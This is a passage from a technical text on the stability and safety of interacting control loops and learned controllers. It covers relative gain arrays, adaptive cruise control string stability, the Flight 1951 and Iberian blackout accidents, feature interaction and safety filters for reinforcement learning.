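### The relative gain array

In 1966 Bristol turned the comparison between 1 and 0.19 into a standard test. The relative gain of a command $u_j$ and a measurement $y_i$ is the effect of the command with all other loops off, divided by its effect while the other loops hold their own measurements constant. If the matrix $G$ lists the steady effect of every command on every measurement, then

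$$\lambda_{ij} = [G]_{ij}\,[G^{-1}]_{ji}$$

and for two loops the first entry is

$$\lambda_{11} = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}}$$

The full table of these numbers is the relative gain array, or RGA. Its rows and columns each add up to 1.

| Cross-effect | Relative gain, heater 1 and room 1 | Relative gain, heater 1 and room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | −4.26 |
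| 1.2 | −2.27 | 3.27 |

Engineers use the array to decide which command should control which measurement. Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* recommends choosing pairs with a relative gain near 1 and avoiding pairs with a negative one. In the plant with cross-effects of 1.2, this means swapping the wiring so that the thermometer in room 2 drives heater 1. With cross-effects of 0.9, the original pairing is right, but its relative gain is above 5, which is a sign that the plant is sensitive to errors in the heaters' output. To warm room 1 by a degree without changing room 2, heater 1 has to add 5.3 units while heater 2 removes 4.7, so a 10% error in either one shifts a room by about half a degree.

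Unlike the summed Q-values in the previous section, the array doesn't change when units are rescaled. It also needs only a model of the plant, so engineers can compute it before training a policy. Engineers still use it. For example, *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) applies it to the loops of a simulated cement plant.

Bristol's argument was partly intuitive, and industry adopted the method on empirical grounds, as Grosdidier (1986) notes in a thesis that rigorously ties the method to stability. Its central result is that if a pair has a negative relative gain and the loops have integral action, at least one of three things is true: the whole system is unstable, that loop is unstable by itself, or switching that loop off makes the rest unstable. The two hand-tuned loops with cross-effects of 1.2 are an example of the first, and the learned component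 that trained beside loop 2 is an example of the second. Even without an integral term, a learned policy faces the same problem with signs if it keeps adjusting its output while an error remains.

A good relative gain is weaker evidence about how connected loops will behave than a bad one. In *Simple Frequency-dependent Tools for Control System Analysis, Structure Selection and Design*, Hovd and Skogestad (1992) describe a plant with three loops in which every chosen pair has a relative gain of exactly 1. They tuned each loop by a standard method, and each was stable alone, but together the loops were unstable until their gains were reduced by a factor of 125. The entries of the relative gain array outside the chosen pairs were all 5 or −5, which was a warning sign. Skogestad and Postlethwaite conclude that this plant should not be controlled with separate loops.

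If coupling is one-way, so that heater 1 affects room 2 but heater 2 doesn't affect room 1, the whole system is stable whenever each loop is stable on its own. The same structure guaranteed convergence for learners whose influences never form a cycle. Performance can still suffer, but relative gains can't be used to detect this because they equal 1 however strong the one-way effect is.

### Small errors in a long line

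In a line of cars under adaptive cruise control (ACC), the coupling is one-way, because each controller adjusts its car's speed to keep a chosen gap to the car in front and does not respond to the car behind. If every car settles behind a steady leader, the whole line eventually settles too. But if each controller enlarges a slowdown by 10%, a dip of 1 m/s at the front grows to $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7 m/s, after 20 cars.

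A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, compare this with the weaker requirement that one car settles behind a steady leader. For small deviations from steady driving, they write a car's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\,\Delta x + b\,v + c\,v_{ahead}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the deviation in the gap, $v$ the deviation in the car's own speed and $v_{ahead}$ that of the car in front. A single car settles if $a > 0$ and $b < 0$. String stability also requires

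$$b^2 - c^2 \ge 2a$$

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a model of this type, with an added sensor delay, to each car at its shortest and longest following distances. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

For one full-size saloon at its shortest setting, their figures give $a = 0.052$, $b = -0.381$ and $c = 0.338$. The car passes the single-car test but fails the other one, because $b^2 - c^2$ is 0.03, which is less than $2a$, at 0.10. To pass both tests with the same gains, it would have to follow about 2.5 seconds behind the car in front, instead of 0.8, and that calculation ignores a sensor delay of almost a second.

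Some disturbances shrink even in an unstable line of cars. In the same simplified calculation, speed changes that repeat more often than about every 23 seconds shrink as they pass through this car, and slower ones grow. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) had found something similar with a 2015 electric car. The models fitted to that car were string unstable, but simulated lines of moderate length still damped some disturbances.

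Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues then put seven of the saloons in a line behind a lead car, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last one dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, and the system handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph along the line, an average of about 23% per car. The model fitted to two-car tests had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so those tests showed that the slowdown would grow but underestimated by how much.

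Later tests mostly agree. Korbmacher and colleagues review trials of five cars in Sweden and ten in Hungary, both of which found string instability. In another trial, in which seven cars drove almost 500 km together on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. The evidence on following distance is mixed. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) collects data on 11 cars with ACC. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, the researchers who introduced this database found that longer time gaps promoted string stability. The American cars, however, failed at both settings. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (2024), Donà, Mattas and colleagues warn that current cars may fail even a simpler test on a line of limited length.

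Electric cars may do better under ACC. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that they had smoother speeds and over 85% fewer critical safety events than combustion cars. But smoother driving isn't the same as string stability, and the electric car from 2015 was not string stable. Human drivers are also a weak standard for comparison. In a well-known experiment, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

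Korbmacher and colleagues blame slow responses, which manufacturers choose for passengers' comfort. Manufacturers don't publish their controllers, but designing for comfort in this way amounts to a local objective. A learned component rewarded for a steady gap and gentle acceleration could develop the same fault, because its reward would not depend on the car behind. This would be more likely if it trained behind a single simulated leader.

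Radio links between cars are one solution. In a test of four cars equipped with both ordinary and connected ACC, the ordinary version was string unstable and the connected version was stable. Reinforcement learning also helped smooth traffic in a 100-vehicle highway test, which a later section describes.

### When is a connection provably stable?

The small-gain theorem gives engineers one way to rule out such failures before they connect anything. The gain of a subsystem is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal. If several subsystems form a loop and the product of their gains is less than 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes around, so the connected system is stable.

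The two rooms form such a circle. A draught cools room 1 by 1 degree, and heater 1 adds a unit to make up for it. That warms room 2 by 0.9 degrees, so loop 2 cuts its heater by 0.9 units, which cools room 1 by 0.81 degrees. The next lap cools room 1 by 0.66 degrees, and the one after that by 0.53. In total, heater 1 supplies 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 extra units, which is the relative gain again. With cross-effects of 1.2, the disturbance grows, because each lap multiplies it by 1.44.

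Real controllers also overshoot, so the theorem must cover the worst case across all disturbance frequencies. For the plant with 0.9, under Skogestad and Postlethwaite's version, each loop tested alone may amplify setpoint changes by a factor of at most 1/0.9, an increase of about 11%, at any frequency.

*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the small-gain theorem to any number of nonlinear subsystems. In the simplest case, an engineer lists in a matrix how strongly each subsystem affects each of the others. For the theorem to apply, the spectral radius of this matrix, roughly the factor by which it scales a signal per application when applied repeatedly, must be below 1.

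Checking control loops in pairs can miss an instability that appears only when all of them run together. For example, suppose each of three rooms has a heater that warms the other two rooms by 0.6 degrees for every degree it warms its own. Each room's controller corrects that room's whole error every 15 minutes. With any two controllers running, a shared error of 1 degree becomes an overshoot of 0.6 degrees, then 0.36, and dies out. With all three running, each room gets 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 degrees of correction, so it overshoots by 1.2 degrees, then 1.44, and the error keeps growing. The spectral radius is 0.6 for two rooms and 1.2 for three.

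The theorem can reject a stable system, because it considers the size of each effect but ignores its sign. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a plant with cross-effects of 5 and −1, which fails the theorem's test badly. With one loop five times faster than the other, the plant oscillates but is stable. Making one loop about 22 times slower than the other removes the oscillation.

Time-scale separation, the rule for nested loops from the section on narrow objectives, lets a slower loop treat a fast enough one as already settled. It doesn't fix the heaters with cross-effects of 1.2, because the sign of each heater's effect is still reversed after the other loop settles. Separation also depends on the fast loop being in service. A learned component that trains above a fast loop 2 learns the reversed sign even more cleanly.

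### Why a neural network is hard to certify

An engineer can read the gains of a PID loop from its settings. For a neural network, the corresponding number is its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. Testing a million pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound on this number, but the small-gain theorem needs an upper bound. Multiplying the largest gains of the network's layers gives an upper bound, but it is often far too high, since there may be no input that produces the largest gain in every layer.

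Researchers have made the calculation more practical. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives a small-gain test whose size depends on the width of the network's last layer, not on the network's depth. A separate algorithm still has to supply the Lipschitz bound. A bound that holds only near normal operation is usually lower than a global one, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) shows that such a local bound is enough if one can prove that the plant never leaves the region where it holds.

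*Neural-ESO* (2026) combines a network with an observer, which is software that estimates quantities no sensor measures. Lowering the network's Lipschitz constant makes the rest of the design easier, because the stability proof then requires lower gains in both the controller and the observer.

The local reward does little to keep the constant low, because $r_1$ barely penalises switching heater 1 between off and full power. A policy that makes that switch over a temperature change of a tenth of a degree has a gain of 30 kW per degree and would fail any small-gain test. Time-scale separation is also hard to establish, because a network has no time constant to look up and its speed of response can differ between a mild day and a cold one.

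### Building stability into the policy

Power grid researchers avoid much of this problem by restricting the form of the neural network before training, so that every policy it can represent is stable.

Rooftop solar panels can push the voltage on a local grid too high or make it fluctuate. The inverters that connect them to the grid can respond by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of AC power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying it raises the voltage at the inverter's own connection point and at others nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage there. As in the two-room problem, each controller affects its neighbors, but here there are many more controllers, and if they are badly designed they can make the voltage oscillate.

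*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) trained a separate policy for each connection point. Without stability constraints, reinforcement learning could produce unstable controllers. Limiting each policy network's Lipschitz constant guaranteed stability, and the average cost was about 18% lower than with the best linear controller. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies the idea of constraining policies to a grid's frequency. Its controllers act on an accumulated signal, much like the integral term in PID. The system stays stable under any policy that strictly increases with this signal, is zero when the signal is zero, and has a finite Lipschitz constant.

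A recent version for voltage comes from Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*. At each step, every inverter moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from its present reactive power to the value its policy calls for. The main requirement is that the policies are monotone, which for separate policies means that a higher local voltage never leads to more reactive power. The grid then settles to a single steady state if

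$$\epsilon < \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{1 + L^2\,\|X\|^2}\right\}$$

$L$ is the Lipschitz constant of all the policies together, and $\|X\|$ measures how strongly reactive power affects the voltages. A network with a high Lipschitz constant now only has to take smaller steps. In the two rooms with cross-effects of 0.9, $\|X\|$ is 1.9. Policies that respond with 1 unit per degree could move up to 43% of the way at each step, while policies that respond with 5 units per degree could move only about 2%.

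The rule wouldn't work for rooms with cross-effects of 1.2, because the proof also relies on a physical property of the grid that these rooms lack. In the grid, if we multiply each change in reactive power by the voltage change at the same point and add up the results, the total is always positive. In the rooms, turning heater 1 up by one unit and heater 2 down by one unit cools room 1 by 0.2 degrees and warms room 2 by 0.2 degrees, so the corresponding total is −0.4. With cross-effects of 0.9, the total is +0.2.

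Any subset of the grid's connection points has the same property. So if each inverter individually follows the monotone rule, the others remain stable when one stops responding and holds its output constant. Heater 1 lacked this protection when loop 2 dropped out.

Yuan and colleagues obtain monotone policies by training a network that can represent only convex functions. The slope of a convex function never decreases, and they use minus the slope as the policy, so training can change the policy without breaking the rule. When inverters can communicate, Yuan and colleagues relax the rule so that the policies have to satisfy it only in total, and one inverter may break it if others compensate. This allows better policies but probably makes the system less tolerant of faults, because the total may no longer satisfy the rule if a compensating inverter drops out.

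In tests on a model of a university campus grid with 49 connection points, 13 of them with controllable solar generators, communication improved performance. The policies learned by imitating an optimiser's solutions rather than by reinforcement learning. The objective still has a hand-picked weight of 100, which balances voltage errors against power losses, but it needs no term for stability.

The proof uses a linear approximation of the grid, so for the real grid it guarantees only that small disturbances die out. It also treats solar output and building demand as constant while the inverters settle, which is time-scale separation again. The proof covers only stability, and because the inverters have limited capacity, the grid can settle at a voltage that is still too high.

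## How can functions that each follow their specification cause an accident?

The control loops in the previous section fail because their reactions are too strong or have the wrong sign. Other accidents come from logic, when each function does what its designers specified but in a combination of circumstances that none of them had planned for.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system, because whether an action is dangerous depends on what everything else is doing at the time. A valve that always closes on command is reliable, but whether closing it is safe depends on what the pipe is for. A heater that often fails to start is unreliable,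 but on a mild day the failure is harmless.

Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low initial flow. Although every part had worked, the reactor overheated and its relief valve released the contents into the air.

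It is fair to call the computer a faulty part because its specification was wrong, but nobody could have found the fault by checking the computer against that specification. Holding the controls still is sensible for most of a batch but dangerous just after the catalyst goes in. An engineer can see the problem only by considering the alarm rule and the chemistry together, which is the purpose of the hazard analysis covered in a later section.

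Reliability still matters, of course. The next accident began with an unreliable altimeter.

### Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

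Two automatic functions controlled the aircraft during the approach. The autothrottle moved the thrust levers to hold the speed the crew had selected. The autopilot raised or lowered the nose to keep the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, and the autothrottle from the left.

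The left altimeter was reading −8 feet, and investigators never established why. A working altimeter would not give that reading even on the ground, but the value was within the instrument's range, and the altimeter's computer labelled it usable. The autothrottle was designed to switch to the right altimeter only if the label indicated a failure, so it kept using the left one.

The autothrottle has a mode that cuts the engines to idle for the last moments of a landing. It starts when the measured height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude or moving to one. All four conditions were met once the crew began descending from 2,000 feet.

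| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 to 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 175, falling to 168 | The crew start the descent and the autothrottle cuts the engines to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew extend the flaps for landing and then select 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | Speed drops below the selected value |
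| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The stall warning starts |

For more than a minute, idle thrust looked right because air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway and above the glide path, so it had to lose both height and speed. After that, the autothrottle should have added power to hold 144 knots, but it kept the engines at idle. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path, and by that measure alone it was succeeding. At a given angle to the airflow, a wing's lift is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 107 knots it produces only 55% of the lift it has at 144. A steeper angle makes up the difference until the wing stalls, when the airflow separates from it and most of the lift disappears.

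The crew had several chances to prevent the crash. The word "RETARD", the name of the landing mode, appeared on both pilots' displays, and the frame around the displayed speed later turned amber and flashed. Their approach was still not stable at 1,000 feet, so airline procedures required them to abandon it in that weather. But they were completing the landing checklist late, and the captain was also instructing the first officer. A third pilot, whose job was to catch oversights, was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. Their manuals did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying the aircraft.

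When the stall warning started, the first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, and the levers stopped about halfway. The autothrottle pulled them back to idle, as it was designed to do whenever a pilot stopped pushing. Nine seconds after the warning, one of the pilots pushed the levers fully forward, but the wing had already stalled. The aircraft was at about 350 feet, and recovery from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude. In simulator tests, pilots could recover if they applied full thrust as soon as the warning started.

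The Flight 1951 accident was only partly an interaction failure, because the altimeter was faulty and the crew made mistakes. But the autothrottle behaved as designed. When investigators later tested an autothrottle of the same type, it responded correctly to a height labelled usable. Nothing on the aircraft stopped the landing mode from starting when the two altimeters disagreed by hundreds of feet. From 2006, new 737s had autothrottle software that compared the two heights and was meant to block the mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. That software did not run on about 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, and the investigators' tests showed that it did not always prevent the problem.

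Boeing knew of earlier cases. In 2004 its safety review board considered two, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and decided that they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. In effect, the design needed the crew to watch the automation while they were relying on it to control the speed.

The official failure rates didn't reveal the danger either. They were low when measured against total flying hours, but the Dutch Safety Board points out that this fault can start the landing mode only during an approach, which is a small part of each flight. Pilots also reported few of the faults. Recorded data from this aircraft showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights. The altimeter's certified failure rate was also wrong, because the calculation ignored possible interactions between its separately certified computer, antennas and cables.

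### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. An expert panel of grid operators and regulators published its conclusions in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, explains the chain of causes, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives more detail.

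The problem was high voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but under Spanish rules at the time, wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to the power they generated. Every cut in their output therefore pushed the voltage up. For example, a solar plant that absorbed 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 if its output fell to 50 MW, however high the voltage was.

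In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to oscillate across the grid. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines need less reactive power and can supply it. The voltage had sometimes been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. They had to reconnect these manually. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

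Just after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power as a result. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and within another two seconds it lost 928 MW in several provinces. Each disconnection removed more reactive power absorption, so the voltage rose further and triggered the next disconnection. By 12:33:21, the AC lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

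The emergency plans in both countries worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. They disconnect customers automatically when the grid's frequency falls, which is the usual sign of too little generation. Here the generators were disconnecting because of high voltage. Cutting off customers, if anything, raises the voltage further, because it reduces the load on the lines.

The panel attributes the blackout to several interacting factors, with no single root cause. These include the fixed ratio, the manual reactors, weak voltage support from conventional power stations and a very small safety margin. Spain sometimes allowed its main grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, but Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. In the panel's simulations, more capacity to control reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Greater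 inertia (more heavy rotating machinery to steady the frequency) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

Here too, some parts failed to meet their specifications. Some generators disconnected at voltages below those in the rules, and some did so instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional generators also missed their reactive power targets too often. Full compliance would probably have slowed the cascade. But the rules permitted the fixed ratio, the manual switching and the thin margin, and they didn't specify how quickly conventional generators should respond to a change in voltage.

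Protective disconnections can spread a problem in the two-room plant as well. Suppose the doorway is open and it is 0 °C outside, so each heater supplies 2 kW to hold both rooms at 20 °C. If the cut-out on heater 2 trips, the rooms cool and heater 1 goes to its full 3 kW, which makes it more likely to reach its own cut-out temperature. If it does, the building has no heating, even though each cut-out has correctly protected its own heater.

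### Two functions and one brake

Software engineers call this problem feature interaction. A feature is a function that designers can specify separately, and two features interact if one changes what the other does. The term comes from telephone networks, where call waiting and call forwarding each specify what happens when someone rings a busy line. A subscriber with both needs a rule for which one applies.

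Driver assistance has the same problem with more at stake. Adaptive cruise control may request acceleration because the car ahead has moved out of the lane, while emergency braking requests full braking because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. Both requests affect the same wheels, so integration logic has to turn them into one command.

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes an automated search for mistakes in such integration logic. The program ran simulated driving scenarios, scored them and altered the best-scoring ones to create more. A scenario scored well if the car came close to breaking a safety requirement, if it exercised an integration rule that earlier scenarios had missed, or if the logic overrode a feature's command and made the situation more dangerous. On two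 versions of an industrial self-driving system, this search found more than twice as many interaction failures as searches that used only rule coverage or only closeness to failure. Experts who knew the system confirmed that the faults were real and that analysis of the features and their requirements had missed them.

*Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, a follow-up by the same group two years later, describes a program that changes the integration logic until the failures disappear. It fixed two industrial systems with four features each in under 16 hours. The result is impressive, but a repaired system has passed only the scenarios it was tested on. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly, from six pairs with four features to 190 pairs with twenty, not counting interactions among three or more.

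### Why not add the commands?

Adding two sensible commands can produce an action that neither function was designed to produce. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and one function steers 10 degrees left to avoid it while another steers 10 degrees right. Either command would work alone. Their sum and average are both zero, so the car goes straight and hits the obstacle.

The arbitrators in the section on separately learned objectives avoid this by adding values instead of commands. If both functions assign high values to turning left and turning right, and −100 to going straight, the total for going straight is −200, so the arbitrator never chooses it.

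Adding commands can also weaken a response without reversing it. A car travelling at 20 m/s has to stop for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Emergency braking requests a deceleration of 8 m/s², which would stop the car in 25 metres. If cruise control requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the logic adds the two, the car slows at only 6 m/s². It then needs 33 metres to stop, so it reaches the pedestrian at more than 6 m/s.

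Residual reinforcement learning also adds two commands, but its learned component trains on the results of the sum. Retuning the classical controller after training removes that protection.

### Priority, optimisation and switching

Engineers have better ways to resolve a conflict. One is a priority rule, which gives control to the more important function, so emergency braking overrides cruise control. Such a rule is easy to understand and test. However, the overridden function may keep calculating. If cruise control has an integral term, the error accumulates during braking and the car may then accelerate too hard, much like the heating controller that stayed on all night while its plant was off. The handover of priority also needs care. On flight 1951, a pilot's push on the thrust levers overrode the autothrottle only for as long as the pilot kept pushing, and nobody was pushing during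 a hurried change of control.

Constrained optimisation instead looks for the command closest to all the requests that also respects a set of limits. In the example with the pedestrian, let $a$ be the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking:

$$\min_a\ (a-2)^2 + (a+8)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le -\frac{20^2}{2 \times 30} = -6.7$$

Without the limit, the result is the average of the two requests, −3 m/s², which is far too weak. The limit changes the result to −6.7 m/s², and the car stops just in time. A real system would add a margin, because the method brakes no harder than the limit requires whenever another function requests acceleration.

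The method's main advantage is that it can handle limits that several actuators share. If the tyres can provide 9 m/s² of acceleration in total, braking at 8 m/s² leaves only $\sqrt{9^2-8^2}$, or about 4 m/s², for steering. Separate priority rules for the brakes and the steering would not account for this. But someone has to write down every limit that matters, and some are awkward to handle. For example, the car can avoid the obstacle by going left or right but not straight, so the optimiser has to choose a side. If the two sides are about equally good, sensor noise could make it keep switching between them.

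With supervisory switching, a supervisor gives one function full control at a time and never blends commands, so the car goes either left or right. Engineers have to prevent rapid switching, often by setting a minimum time between switches, because alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each is stable alone. The supervisor's conditions for switching must also be right. The autothrottle's landing mode depended on logic of this kind, which switched correctly for an altitude of -8 feet, but the aircraft was not at that altitude.

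All these methods need a visible conflict between commands, and for most of flight 1951's approach there wasn't one. The autopilot was moving the tail surfaces to hold the glide path while the autothrottle held the thrust levers at idle. Each had its own actuator, so an arbitrator would have had no competing commands to choose between. The conflict was in their effects on the aircraft's speed. In Spain, too, each plant controlled its own equipment, but their effects combined in the grid's voltage.

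### What carries over to learned components?

Neither accident involved a learned controller. The aircraft's automation followed fixed logic, and the Spanish plants followed fixed ratios and preset thresholds. Any lesson for learned components therefore rests on analogy.

The analogy is strongest where one part depends on how another behaves. Holding the glide path by raising the nose is safe only if something else maintains the speed. A learned component can depend on its neighbours similarly, as heater 1's policy depended on loop 2, but the dependence develops during training and nobody writes it down.

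Protective actions can also contribute to an accident by shifting load to other equipment. If a learned component's neighbours never trip in the simulator, training gives it no experience of what happens when they do.

A learned autothrottle would not necessarily have done worse on flight 1951. If its reward were minus the squared error in airspeed, and it had no separate landing mode, it would probably have added thrust as the speed fell. But an autothrottle also has to close the throttles at touchdown. If it had learned to do that from the left altimeter, it could have made the same mistake. The crew might also have had less warning, because a neural network has no named modes to display unless someone adds them, so the word "RETARD" might never have appeared.

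The investigators' method also applies only partly to a neural network. They could list the exact conditions for the landing mode and test all eight certified software versions with false heights. Engineers can test a neural network with false heights too, but they have no list of conditions showing which other inputs would produce the same response.

Research on robots suggests that learned systems can have similar failures. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) survey robots and vehicles whose perception, planning and control layers often include learned models. They argue that safe layers don't necessarily make a safe system, because actions that are each justified locally can combine into a dangerous sequence. For example, a language model can produce a plan that reads sensibly but uses tools in an unsafe order. They also observe that layers rarely pass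 on the uncertainty in their outputs, so a robot may act forcefully on a doubtful reading when it should slow down or look again. The left altimeter's "usable" label had a similar effect.

This is weaker evidence than an accident investigation. The claim about safe layers is a general argument with no measured failure rate, and some of the survey's examples involve a part that simply failed, such as a vision system that misclassified a pedestrian. Ma and colleagues also contrast these robots with traditional systems, where they think engineers can often enforce safety in the control layer, but Flight 1951 and the blackout suggest the contrast is smaller than it sounds. Learning does add a difficulty, because each time engineers retrain a component, it may start to depend on its neighbours in a new way, even if its written specification hasn't changed.

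## What changes when a learned component acts behind a safety filter?

If a safety filter stops every unsafe command before it reaches the equipment, designers might be able to leave safety out of the reward. The undivided reward for heater 1 would lose its terms for boiler overload and overheating, along with two weights that designers would otherwise have to guess. A theorem from 2025 supports this idea under strict conditions. Experiments show that it can fail if the learner comes to rely on the filter or if the learner and the filter work against each other.

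### How a filter decides

A car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s shows what a filter has to work out. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s², stopping takes

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 5} = 40 \text{ m}$$

At 39 metres the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision, so the filter has to act at 40 metres or earlier. To do that, it needs the car's speed and a model of its brakes as well as the distance.

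The simplest design is the simplex architecture, which switches from the main controller to a backup controller. In the car, the backup brakes at full strength. Suppose the filter predicts ten times a second where the policy's command would put the car one step later. If the car could still stop from there, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, the backup takes over. At a steady 20 m/s, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the switch happens between 42 and 40 metres.

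Hobbs and colleagues distinguish explicit filters, which use a safe region worked out in advance (such as the formula above), from implicit ones, which simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. Simulation needs more computing while the plant runs, but it suits plants too complicated for a formula. Designers also choose when the main controller gets control back. A latched filter keeps control until a set release condition is met, while an unlatched one returns it as soon as the plant is safe again.

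A barrier filter changes the command as little as possible instead of replacing it. It uses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, $h = d - v^2/10$, which is the distance that would be left over after a full stop. A common version lets this margin shrink by no more than a fraction $k$ of itself per second. At each step it solves

$$\min_u\ (u - u_{policy})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

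where $u$ is the acceleration, negative for braking. For the car, the condition works out as $u \le -5(1 - kh/v)$. With $k = 0.5$ and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter forbids any acceleration at 80 metres, requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 60 metres and requires full braking at 40. The ride is smoother than with a simplex filter, but the corrections start while the car still has plenty of room.

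Shields suit rules about sequences of events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute shields from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". Their example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

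The designer writes down these rules and a coarse model of everything the tank might do. Software combines the two into a 602-state game in which an opponent picks the worst possible flows. It then finds every state from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states. For example, the shield won't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres and fill it. A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

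### When safety can leave the reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a good enough filter can handle safety for the learned component without reducing its long-run performance.

The failure set contains every state that must never occur. For the car, these are the states where it has reached the obstacle. The largest safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever, so for the car it is every state with $d \ge v^2/10$. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 39 metres from the obstacle, is in neither set. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the plant inside the largest safe set, and $A_{safe}(s)$ denotes the set of safe actions in state $s$.

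A perfect filter $\phi$ always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe:

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{safe}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \in A_{safe}(s)$$

The filtered decision process is the learner's problem with this filter treated as part of the plant. The learner proposes $a$, the plant receives $\phi(s,a)$, and the next state and reward depend on the filtered action.

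The theorem has three parts. Training is safe from the first step, because no proposal can take the plant out of the safe set. Any learning algorithm that converges on an ordinary problem of this type also converges on the filtered one. Finally, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered process will, when run behind the same filter on the real plant, come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return any always-safe policy could achieve there.

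The core of the proof is short. The filter can output every safe action and nothing else, so searching over all proposals is the same as searching over the safe actions:

$$\max_{a} Q(s,\phi(s,a)) = \max_{a \in A_{safe}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

The two problems therefore have the same best values in every state.

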